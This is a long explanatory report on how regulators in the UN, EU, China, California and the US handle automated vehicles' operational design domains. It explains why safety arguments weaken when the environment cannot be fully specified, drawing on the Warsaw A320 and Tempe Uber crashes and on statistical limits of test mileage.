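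A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits systems with very different ODDs, but it gives the assessor a lot of discretion. In September the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. Unless the text changes, authorities will each have to decide how to check those requirements, and may reach different conclusions about the same car.

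The draft also calls for an independent review of the safety case. According to the Alliance, the draft does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company or what qualifications the reviewer needs.

### What the maker reports afterwards

The draft requires the maker to notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and report periodically on wider trends, according to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation. Recommendations summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would have the vehicle's data recorder log the time of each ODD exit and fallback response, and detailed data from around a collision. Exits that the system did not detect would appear only in the sensor data.

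The reporting rules also have a gap that matters for blocked streets. A maker must report that a vehicle failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to, but SAE's *ADS* (2026) reads the regulation as not requiring a report that the vehicle reached one in an unsafe place. On that reading, a maker would not have to report a robotaxi just for stopping across a fire station's exit, although an injury or a crash could make the stop reportable. In July the drafting group removed wording about the choice of stopping place from its guidance and postponed deciding what to do when that choice may have contributed to a collision.

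Carmakers think some of the other thresholds are too low. The Alliance complains that "medical attention" could cover someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy, and that a car may need towing just because a minor impact broke a sensor.

### Europe, China, California and federal law

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does the duty reach conditions the maker did not declare? | Who checks the declared ODD? |
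|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Not in force before late January 2027 | Yes, if they are reasonably foreseeable | The approval authority, before sale |
| GTR 26 | Established, but needs national law | The same | Depends on the country |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, last amended in March 2026 | Partly, through the hazard analysis | The approval authority, before sale |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028 | Probably much as in the UN draft, on which it builds | Unclear |
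| California's ODD rule | Approved in April 2026 | Not by itself | The DMV, when it considers a permit |
| US federal law | No standard for automated driving | Yes, if they reveal a safety defect | Nobody routinely; NHTSA may investigate later |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Its central duty is that the maker's documents must show that the system is free from unreasonable risks "within the declared ODD and boundaries" (reproduced in Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving*). In March 2026 the Commission added technical specifications for automated valet parking (European Commission, 2026).

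The required hazard analysis goes further than that phrase, which seems to confine the duty to the declared domain. The analysis must also cover situations inside the ODD in which the vehicle creates a risk because it does not understand its surroundings, or misunderstands them. For example, the car might take a road worker for an ordinary pedestrian. The maker cannot dismiss such a case just because the ODD does not mention it, but somebody still has to think of it during the analysis.

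The EU authority must also test, or have others test, selected functions on a track, the car's behaviour in real traffic, and a number of critical scenarios, such as an object that is hard to detect, a missing remote operator, or arrival at an ODD boundary. It spot-checks the maker's safety argument and examines whether the tests cover enough scenarios. This is the most direct published check on a declared boundary among the rules compared here. Most of it starts from the maker's documents, but the authority may add its own scenarios to look for limits that the maker left out.

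The regulation also requires evidence that the system will not increase risk compared with human driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The comparison by scenario matters because a manufacturer can beat the overall human average by choosing an easy ODD. If human drivers crash four times per million miles overall but only twice in dry daylight, a system restricted to dry daylight that crashes three times per million miles does better than the overall average but worse than human drivers in the same conditions.

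China's standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems gives detailed instructions for stopping, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. A Level 3 car must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. After that, nobody can switch the system on again until the car has been restarted. A Level 4 vehicle must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how serious the failure is. Rules like these apply whatever the reason for stopping, so they could help in an unforeseen situation, provided the car detects that it has to stop. China's representative told a UN meeting in January that the national rule builds on the draft GTR with more detailed provisions.

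California has the most direct self-enforcement rule. A manufacturer must certify that it designed its vehicles to be incapable of autonomous operation outside the ODD. Read literally, this requirement is impossible to meet for weather, because fog can form around a moving car. If the system then switched itself off, nobody would be driving. The rule is workable only if bringing the car to a safe stop does not count as operating outside the ODD.

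The certification also restricts a car only as much as its ODD does. A promise to stay inside a map boundary is strong and easy to check. But Waymo's approved ODD includes all rain and fog, so a promise to stay inside it would not keep a car off a flooded street. The DMV's stronger power is to suspend or restrict a permit, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving. It can do so whether or not the cars have left their ODD.

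The United States has no federal standard for automated driving, so none requires an automated car to have an ODD or stay inside one. In *G104 “Driver-Out” Readiness*, Balk (2026) lists the federal tools as safety standards, exemptions from them, action on defects, and research. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the existing standards, which by law must be objective. A requirement to stay inside the ODD would fit poorly among them because each manufacturer's ODD is different. In 2025 NHTSA wrote that the "data, methods, and metrics" for performance standards on automated driving did not yet exist.

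Federal law leaves most of the rest to recalls. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes and calls these reports a primary source of information about potential defects. The test for a defect is whether it poses an unreasonable risk to safety, so a maker cannot avoid a recall by showing that its car was within its declared ODD. In this respect, federal law covers unforeseen conditions better than a rule based on declared limits. But it takes effect only once the cars are on the road, and usually after something has gone wrong.

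The UN rules are unlikely to change this any time soon. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy GTR 26 into its regulations, though GTR 26 may influence them. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until July 2027. The proposed chapters include safety cases and roadworks, but none is devoted to the ODD.

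### Should makers define their own limits?

All of these rules let the maker choose the ODD. The best reason is that the maker knows what its system can do. A regulator that wrote one ODD for everybody would have to require a shuttle in Phoenix to handle snow, or set limits too loose to protect anyone. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) adds that a maker can start with a small ODD in a well-mapped area and expand it as evidence accumulates.

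The Alliance also argues that makers have a strong incentive to be precise, because "a loosely defined ODD increases the manufacturer's validation burden". This argument is good where an authority demands evidence of that validation before sale, but much weaker where the maker certifies its own vehicles, because a broad claim then has few consequences for the maker until a car fails.

A maker can also benefit from an ODD that is too narrow. Excluding a dangerous condition lowers the crash rate in the safety case, but it makes people safer only to the extent that the car enforces the exclusion. Suppose a car crashes once per million miles in clear weather and 50 times per million miles in fog, and that 1% of the miles on its routes are foggy. If it drives in both, it averages 1.49 crashes per million miles. Excluding fog from the ODD reduces the rate in the safety case to 1. If the car cannot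 detect fog and drives on, the real rate is still 1.49. If it detects and avoids 80% of the foggy miles, the real rate is about 1.1.

Vague wording creates a different problem, because nobody can test an undefined boundary beforehand. If an ODD permits driving in "suitable" weather, the maker can argue after a crash in heavy rain that the car was outside its domain. The Alliance replies that ISO 34503 already covers how to specify an ODD, so more detailed UN rules would add little. But that standard lets the writer choose the level of detail, so a maker could follow its format and still leave out a condition that matters.

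Consumer Reports wants independent assessment, by NHTSA or outside experts, to keep safety cases from becoming "unreviewed self-attestations". It also wants crash reports to state whether the system was outside its ODD. It wants manufacturers to report how many miles their systems drive, because crash rates cannot be calculated from crash counts alone. In another comment, it objects to NHTSA letting manufacturers redact crash narratives. Without these narratives, outsiders can hardly judge whether a claim that the system had left its ODD is plausible.

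The Alliance answers that no country has the technical capacity to review safety cases in the depth the draft GTR envisages, and that waiting for approval would delay technology that could save lives. It prefers audits of documents, with monitoring and enforcement after deployment. The shortage of expertise is a serious problem for a full review, but checking the ODD is a smaller job. For each excluded condition, an assessor could ask how the car detects it, at what threshold, and what the car does next. An exclusion without those answers would not count in the maker's favour. This would make it much harder for a maker to exclude a condition merely for convenience, though it would not reveal conditions that everyone had overlooked.

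AAMVA would strengthen the UN rules so that vehicles operate only within their validated limits. It suggests a standard way to indicate whether a car is inside its approved ODD, and an international database of cases in which cars were outside it. A precise ODD could also help connect approval with other laws. *Type Approval for ADS* (Lujan Tutusaus, Hidalgo and Flix, 2026) examines possible mismatches among the regulations on automated vehicles and gives the ODD an important role in resolving them.

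The UN group has listed the description of the ODD for its second phase of work, which is due to produce draft proposals by January 2029.

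## Why does a safety argument fail when the environment is not fully specified?

A maker that wants approval for an automated vehicle has to get from a list of declared conditions to the claim that the vehicle is safe. In its simplest form, the usual argument has four premises:

1. The designers have described the environment in which the system will work.
2. They have found the hazards in that environment and reduced the risk to an acceptable level.
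3. The system stays in that environment.
4. The environment does not change in ways that matter.

Therefore the system is acceptably safe.

According to Rueß and Burton, traditional safety engineering relied on a well-defined operating context and on a responsible human as a fallback, and certification still requires a correct and complete specification before operation begins. They argue that AI systems no longer meet these conditions. If they are right, a traditional safety argument is hard to sustain for an AI system whose environment cannot be fully specified.

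### What follows from a false assumption

In the 1990s the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how claims about a machine depend on claims about the world around it. Zave writes that when it comes to requirements, the environment is "the only thing". Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the relation as

E, S ⊢ R.

R is the requirement, a condition that people want to be true in the world. S is the specification of the machine, which covers only what the machine can sense or control directly. E is a set of statements about the environment that should hold whatever the machine does. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a student glossary, calls such a statement "domain knowledge" or a "domain assumption". The right name depends on whether the statement is true.

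The symbol ⊢ means that E and S are enough to prove R without any other facts about the world. Jackson distinguishes this from the weaker claim that R happens to hold whenever E and S do. The weaker claim would be a further assertion about the environment, and it might be true only because of something nobody wrote down.

His example is a lift. The requirement is that the car stop level with the floor, but the software cannot observe the car's exact position and can only read a sensor and switch a motor. The designers therefore rely on two facts about the equipment. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the software switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough.

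Suppose wear changes the 8 inches to 8.3. The statement in E is now false, but the car stops a twentieth of an inch above the floor and nobody notices. If wear changes the figure to 14 inches, the car stops almost 6 inches too high and people trip. The software and the gap in the argument are the same in both cases. A false assumption leaves the conclusion unsupported, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. A system with a broken safety argument can therefore run for years because it has a margin that its designers never claimed.

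### An A320 that had landed on one leg

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw in heavy rain and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) found that the aircraft was serviceable. Its braking devices worked only under certain conditions, which were used as signs that the aircraft was on the ground.

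| Device | Condition for use |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers, panels that reduce the wings' lift | Both main shock absorbers compressed, each by a load of at least 6,300 kg, or wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots |
| Reverse thrust | Both main shock absorbers compressed |
| Wheel brakes, in their normal mode | Wheels on both sides turning at more than 80% of a reference speed |

Such conditions are needed because reverse thrust in the air can bring an aircraft down. In Jackson's terms, R is the requirement that the devices work on the runway and stay locked in flight, and S is the set of conditions in the table. The argument also needs a statement in E that an aircraft on the runway presses down on both main legs or spins the wheels on both sides.

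That statement was false for nine seconds. Other crews had reported wind shear, a sudden change of wind, so the pilots approached 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked right to counter a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the wings were still carrying so much weight that the left landing gear did not register contact for another 755 metres. The wheel brakes took about four seconds more to start working. Water on the runway probably made the tyres slide from the start, which may explain why the wheels were slow to spin up. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reverse thrust, and the aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

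The investigators put the crew's decisions first among the causes, and added the design of the braking system and the manual's lack of information about longer landing distances. A rough calculation supports their caution about blaming the software. At the average deceleration it later achieved, 2.1 metres per second squared, the aircraft needed about 1,820 metres to stop from its speed at first contact, and it had 2,030 metres left. To stop in time, it needed the braking devices to take full effect within a little over two seconds. After the left landing gear registered contact, the spoilers took two seconds to deploy fully and reverse thrust took five.

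Other manufacturers also relied on this assumption. The Independent reported during the inquiry that early investigations had found "a previously unknown problem" in automatic braking, and that many airliners from other makers used the same system. The investigators recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. With an override, safety would no longer depend on the false statement, but it would depend on a new assumption, that pilots would never use the override in the air.

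The aircraft also landed outside its operating limits, with a tailwind of 18 knots when the limit was 10. The tower's last wind report to the crew implied a headwind of about 9 knots on that runway, but the weather data had reached the tower late. A cockpit display showed the true wind, and the pilots discussed the change but did not act on it. They were responsible for keeping the system in its environment and had the information they needed, but still failed, so the classical argument was weaker than it looked even with a trained crew on board.

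### How a few miles outside can double the risk

A safety case for a given ODD usually reports how often harm occurs inside it. The public is exposed to the total, which also includes any driving outside:

total rate = (1 − p) × r_in + p × r_out,

where p is the share of miles outside the ODD, and r_in and r_out are the rates of harm per mile inside and outside.

Suppose a robotaxi causes harm once per 10 million miles inside its ODD and once per 10,000 miles outside it, and that it is outside the ODD without noticing for 0.1% of its miles. For a car that drives 150 miles a day, that is about 240 metres a day. Over 10 million miles, it would cause an average of 0.999 harmful events in the 9.99 million miles inside the ODD and one in the 10,000 miles outside it. The unnoticed excursions therefore roughly double the number of harmful events.

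The table shows what various changes would do to the average number of harmful events in 10 million miles.

| Change | Inside | Outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Halve the rate of harm inside | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Halve the unnoticed excursions | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Eliminate all harm inside | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Let excursions grow to 1% of miles | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |

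Even if the car caused no harm inside its operational design domain (ODD), half the original harm would remain. Catching the car's excursions outside the ODD is worth as much as improving its normal driving, but a safety case limited to the ODD would not count that benefit.

These rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on the ratio between them. If driving outside the ODD were only ten times as dangerous as driving inside, the same excursions would raise the total by less than 1%. A quiet street just beyond the map may be no more dangerous than the streets on it, while a flooded underpass could be much more than 1,000 times as dangerous, the ratio assumed here. The developer usually can't say which ratio applies, because tests of the declared conditions do not measure r_out. The value of p is also hard to measure.

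### A pedestrian where the software expected none

The 2018 Uber crash happened inside the system's operational design domain (ODD). On the evening of 18 March, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had limited its testing there to mapped urban and rural roads, speeds up to 45 mph, and weather without snow or heavy rain, but allowed driving at night. The road was dry and lit. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times.

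The software predicted where objects would go partly by assigning them goals, such as following a lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the software could still predict such a pedestrian's path from their movement if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. But it classified the woman in this case alternately as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her previous positions every time the label changed.

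| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | It changed the label several times and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It planned to steer around an unknown, stationary object |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency but held back its braking for one second, in case of a false alarm |
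| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because the hardest braking it allowed itself could no longer prevent a collision |

The car hit her at 39 mph.

The system had not malfunctioned, and it reported no fault during the trip. The argument for its safety relied on a human operator to watch the road and brake in an emergency. She had been streaming a video on her phone and had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, Uber's poor oversight of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

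Uber's operators told investigators that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered such pedestrians. Uber therefore knew that the assumption was false, but it had not made provision for these pedestrians in the software. The operator was the remaining safeguard, so the safety argument also had to assume that she would be watching.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

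After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could predict a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, which corrected one false assumption. Uber also made the software keep an object's previous positions when its label changed. This repair is more general, because software that has recorded an object moving steadily towards the car's lane can predict a collision even if the label is wrong and nobody anticipated that kind of object.

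### Why nobody can fully describe what a camera will receive

Uber's engineers could have added a line about pedestrians, but no description can cover everything a camera might see. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses a junction as an example. A description for planning a route can list the lanes, lights, signs and traffic, but one for a neural network that interprets camera images must also cover illumination, weather, and the colour and texture of everything in view. The combinations are practically infinite at the level of pixels.

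A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nearly all of them are noise, but nobody can write a rule that picks out the images a camera might record at a road junction, let alone those in which a neural network would miss a pedestrian.

An ODD is therefore always a coarse description, and Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine every relevant property of the world. The robotaxi might be within its limits on rain and visibility while a low sun reflects off a wet road behind a person in a pale coat. The car is then inside its ODD, but a safety argument cannot conclude from this that the network can handle the camera's image.

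The researchers suggest using the ODD to plan data collection instead. Developers decide which roads, weather and times of day to record, and rely on varied real driving to supply the details that nobody specified. The researchers prefer this to test tracks and synthetic images, which contain less of this variety. But any finite sample will include few or no examples of the rarest conditions.

Jackson sees a similar difficulty beyond cameras. He argues that engineers build computers so that their instructions have exact meanings, whereas "an unbounded collection of considerations" may bear on any statement about the physical world. A general statement about the environment can therefore have unlimited exceptions. For example, a crosswind, extra speed and a film of water can make the Warsaw assumption false, even though "an aircraft on the runway presses down on both legs" sounds like simple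 physics.

### When the environment changes

A description of the environment that was adequate at release can become inadequate later. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which nobody had foreseen. Many training datasets contained no images of them, so a detector would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian. A car that predicts the rider will move at walking pace may then misjudge how soon the rider will reach its lane, even though the road, the weather and the written ODD have not changed.

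The system can also change its surroundings. Jackson points out that E must describe the environment as it will be once the machine is in use, and says that traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict. For instance, if people learn that robotaxis always brake for them, they may step into the road more often than they did when the developers collected their data. Tests before release cannot fully measure this response, because it depends on many robotaxis already being on the streets.

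### What the standards assume

Koopman and Widen trace the classical argument through the definitions in several safety standards. They object to the phrase "a given operating environment" in the 2017 issue of Defence Standard 00-56 because it limits the safety argument to stated conditions without requiring anyone to show that the system stays within them. The phrase "a given application" has the same weakness. If a feature is only for motorways, a safety case about motorways can be correct and still irrelevant to a driver who switches the feature on elsewhere. They argue that when no human is in charge, the definition of "safe" has to include enforcing the limits, and they propose new definitions that include it.

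Koopman and Widen also examine two standards for road vehicles. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, meaning failures or behaviour that departs from the design intent. On its own, it does not cover harm from a system that behaves as designed in a situation the design did not allow for, as happened in Tempe. They add that in practice the industry reduces the risk from each hazard separately, and that the standard does not explicitly require anyone to add up the risks. If 1,000 separate hazards each caused harm once per 10 billion miles, each might look negligible, but together they would cause harm once per 10 million miles.

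ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that are unsafe even though they have no faults. It covers two kinds of weakness, incomplete specifications and technical limits such as a sensor's range. Either can stay harmless until a triggering condition makes the system behave hazardously. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, developers train a network on data that lacks one kind of stop sign. The triggering condition is the first such sign the car meets, and the car may drive past it. If the network misclassifies it as another sign that means stop, the car still stops and the gap in the training data goes unnoticed.

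The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Developers then search for unknown hazardous scenarios and deal with the ones they find, until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. Koopman and Widen object that this presumes developers can find enough scenarios before release. They doubt that this is always possible if the hazards have a heavy tail, with very many kinds that are each very rare.

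However, ISO 21448 does not treat the list of scenarios as complete. Abrecht and colleagues report that clause 11 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires them to monitor vehicles in use, both to check the estimate of remaining risk and to find new risks as the surroundings change. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that the standard provides for this continued improvement.

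ISO 21448 assumes, as Koopman and Widen do, that some hazardous scenarios will be unknown at release. It calls for developers to show by then that the risk from those scenarios is acceptable, but Koopman and Widen think the evidence may be too weak to show this. Whether it is too weak depends partly on how well statistics can estimate hazards that nobody has seen yet. Monitoring in service doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the public has already been exposed to a missing scenario by the time monitoring reveals it.

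### Does every argument need assumptions?

Defenders of the classical approach can reply that every safety argument makes assumptions. The formula supports this reply, because without the environment assumptions E, a specification about sensors and motors implies nothing about people in lifts. It would be unfair to reject an argument just because it assumes something about the world.

Some assumptions are much safer than others. According to van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, statements that follow from natural laws can be expected to hold always, but two other kinds need special scrutiny. A domain hypothesis may have exceptions, such as "handbrakes are never used below −50°". An expectation concerns how people or other parts of the world will behave, and the machine cannot enforce it. The assumption at Warsaw that the legs would be compressed was a domain hypothesis, and the assumption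 in Tempe that the operator would be attentive was an expectation. Van Lamsweerde notes that expectations may call for action to make them come true, such as written procedures. Uber had such procedures, but did not check well enough that operators followed them.

His running example, an automatic handbrake, shows how an assumption can fail for reasons that seem unrelated to the system. The software releases the brake when the engine speeds up, because drivers press the accelerator when they want to set off. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, so switching it on in a parked car with the engine running would release the handbrake. An engineer who studied only brakes and drivers would have no reason to consider air conditioning.

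This objection limits what critics can demand, but it does not justify the premise that the designers have fully described the environment. Engineers can test and monitor the assumption that the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, and they can replace it with a more cautious figure. A successful test cannot confirm the assumption that the designers have listed everything that matters, and no sensor can detect when it stops being true. An argument is stronger if it relies more on assumptions of the first kind and less on the second, as the earlier stopping-distance envelope does.

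### Can careful readers fix the definitions?

The existing phrase "given environment" can also be read more broadly, to include everything the vehicle might meet after leaving its ODD. ISO 26262 already defines an operational situation as a scenario that can occur during a vehicle's life, without mentioning an ODD. A conscientious developer could include unnoticed or forced exits from the ODD, and changing surroundings, in a safety case without waiting for a new standard.

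Koopman and Widen anticipate this reply. They answer that companies concerned mainly with compliance have a strong incentive to choose the reading that is cheapest to comply with, and that a standard should be clear without separate guidance. They give no data on how companies read these definitions, but the incentive is plausible. Tesla, for example, told the NTSB that ODD limits do not apply to driver assistance, a reading that requires little of the manufacturer.

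The objection is therefore correct about what the standards allow, but not about what they ensure. The broad reading also creates a problem for its defenders, because it is much harder to believe that someone has described the "given environment" if it covers everything the vehicle might meet.

### Would a narrower ODD restore the argument?

The most practical response is to shrink the ODD until the designers can describe it fully. A smaller area contains fewer kinds of hazard, so the same amount of testing covers each one more often. The classical safety argument works reasonably well for airport shuttles on fenced-off courses.

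On public roads, a narrower ODD helps less. Uber's cars had driven the same short loop tens of thousands of times, yet their software made no proper provision for a person crossing the road. Abrecht and colleagues use an even narrower example, a single junction, but nobody can describe even that in the detail that a camera records.

Narrowing the ODD also moves some of the risk outside it. Suppose the maker of the robotaxi excludes all rain, and this halves the harm inside the ODD to 0.5 events per 10 million miles. The car now reaches its limits more often, so suppose that unnoticed excursions double to 0.2% of its miles. If driving outside the ODD were as dangerous as before, the total would rise from 2.0 events to 2.5, although the safety case would show an improvement. The increase would probably be smaller, since the newly excluded drizzle is less dangerous than the storms that were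 already excluded. If the extra excursions were less than half as dangerous as the original ones, they would cause fewer than 0.5 harmful events, and the total would fall.

This objection holds where something physical or organisational keeps the surroundings simple, such as a barrier, a locked gate or a site manager who controls who comes in. A fence along a shuttle's track keeps people off it, including those the designers never thought about, but excluding pedestrians from an ODD does not keep them off the road.

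## How much remains unseen after testing?

Developers who cannot list every hazard can still drive many test miles and fix the problems they find. How well this works depends on how many different hazards the total risk is spread across.

Imagine two cities. In the city with few hazards, there are 100, and each arises once per million miles. In the city with many, there are 100,000, and each arises once per billion miles. In either city a car meets a hazard once every 10,000 miles on average, or about 1,000 times in 10 million test miles. If the encounters are independent, the chance that a hazard with a rate of λ per mile never turns up in T miles is

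e^(−λT).

In the few-hazard city, λT is 10 and the chance that a given hazard remains unseen is 0.005%, so the car has very likely met all 100 hazards. In the many-hazard city, λT is 0.01 and the chance is 99%. Nearly all of the car's roughly 1,000 encounters there are with different hazards, which leaves about 99,000 hazards unseen.

Suppose engineers repair each hazard perfectly after the first encounter. The table shows how far the car would then drive, on average, between hazards.

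| Test miles | City with 100 hazards | City with 100,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
| 1 million | 27,000 miles | 10,010 miles |
| 10 million | 220 million miles | 10,100 miles |
| 1 billion | Practically unlimited | 27,000 miles |
| 10 billion | Practically unlimited | 220 million miles |

In the many-hazard city, after 10 million miles of driving and almost 1,000 repairs, the average gap between encounters with hazards is only 100 miles longer. Each repair also requires at least one encounter first, and in a driverless service some of those encounters will be crashes.

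In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) makes the same comparison with every distance 100 times longer. A billion miles of testing then raises the average gap from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. He calls the problem a heavy-tail ceiling because the risk is spread over so many rare hazards.

The more hazards each repair covers, the higher the ceiling. After the Tempe crash, Uber made its software remember an object's earlier positions when its label changed, which helps with many kinds of object at once. If each repair in the many-hazard city removed 100 related hazards, 10 million test miles would raise the average gap to 27,000 miles, and 100 million would raise it to 220 million miles. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman accepts that generalising from observed events will help but doubts that it will be enough. Repairs can also fail. In *Edge Cases and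 the Long Tail of Safety*, he cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

The argument also depends on whether hazards on real roads follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Koopman's 2018 slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) says only that if the tail is heavy, finding enough unknown hazards before release might cost too much. By 2026 Koopman expected a heavy tail on open roads. A developer with good records could partly answer the question from its data.

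### Estimating the chance of something new

Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate how often unseen things will turn up while they were trying to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. If a record contains n events, and f₁ kinds of event appear in it exactly once, then

P(the next event is of a new kind) ≈ f₁ / n.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events, and 400 kinds have occurred just once. The chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 400/10,000, or 4%. This is because an event picked at random from the record has a 4% chance of being the only one of its kind, in which case it would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. If the 10,000 events came from 10 million miles, a new kind should appear about every 25,000 miles.

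A developer could use the estimate to tell the two imaginary cities apart without knowing how many hazards either contains. After 10 million miles in the many-hazard city, about 990 of the 1,000 encounters would be with hazards seen only once, which gives an estimate of 99%. In the few-hazard city, each hazard would have appeared about ten times, so the estimate would be close to zero.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) states the estimate's main assumption, which is that the events are independent samples from a single distribution. If that holds, the paper's worst-case bound limits the typical error with 10,000 events to at most about 0.8 percentage points. Driving does not fit the assumption well, because one storm can flood fifty streets in an afternoon and a move to a new city changes the distribution. The estimate also misses any event that the car failed to notice or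 that nobody recorded.

Even a perfect estimate would give only the total probability of new kinds, a limit that *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes for such results in general. The 4% might be mostly harmless, such as strange hats, or mostly deadly. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) proposes weighting each situation by its consequences, but somebody would have to supply weights for situations that nobody has seen.

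How much remains unseen depends heavily on how finely situations are divided into kinds. Pal and colleagues sorted recordings from body-worn motion sensors into 14 kinds by activity, and into 78 when they also distinguished the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and conclude that the problem is general. But few diagnoses could reach five examples among 275 admissions, so the figure reflects the small sample and the detailed codes as well as the variety of illness.

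Driving data have the same difficulty. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) points out that a developer who used only two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", could reach full coverage immediately. It therefore separates coverage from completeness, which is the extent to which the data and the categories contain every relevant detail. The paper applies its measures to HighD, a dataset of recorded motorway traffic.

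*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes an urn calculation by Hauer and colleagues, the closest method to Good-Turing in driving research. They assume a probability for a missing category and calculate how many recordings a developer needs to be reasonably sure of catching it. If the category makes up one recording in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 recordings for a 95% chance of catching it. This is useful for planning, but the developer has to assume how rare the missing category is, whereas Good-Turing estimates the unseen share from the recordings. No robotaxi company appears to have published how many kinds of surprise its cars have encountered exactly once. The figure would be easy to produce, but outsiders would need to know how the company had defined the kinds.

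### What failure-free miles can show

Developers can also ignore the kinds and count only harm. If the true rate of some harmful event is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without the event, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than

3 / n.

Koopman (2023) told Congress that average American drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet therefore needs 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. One death raises the requirement to about 470 million. *Data*, a report on the Arizona site tucson.com, describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another vehicle, whose driver fled. A comparison that counts every crash by human drivers, regardless of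 fault, has to count this death too, although few people would blame the Waymo.

The rule sets a hard limit on what testing can establish about very demanding reliability targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the average time to failure is 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

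They also examined whether repairs could shorten the testing. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs, and uses the curve to predict the rate after the last repair. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the flight target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about a wider range of evidence, including models of a system's structure and good engineering practice. Combining these kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but not claims as strong as the flight target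 requires.

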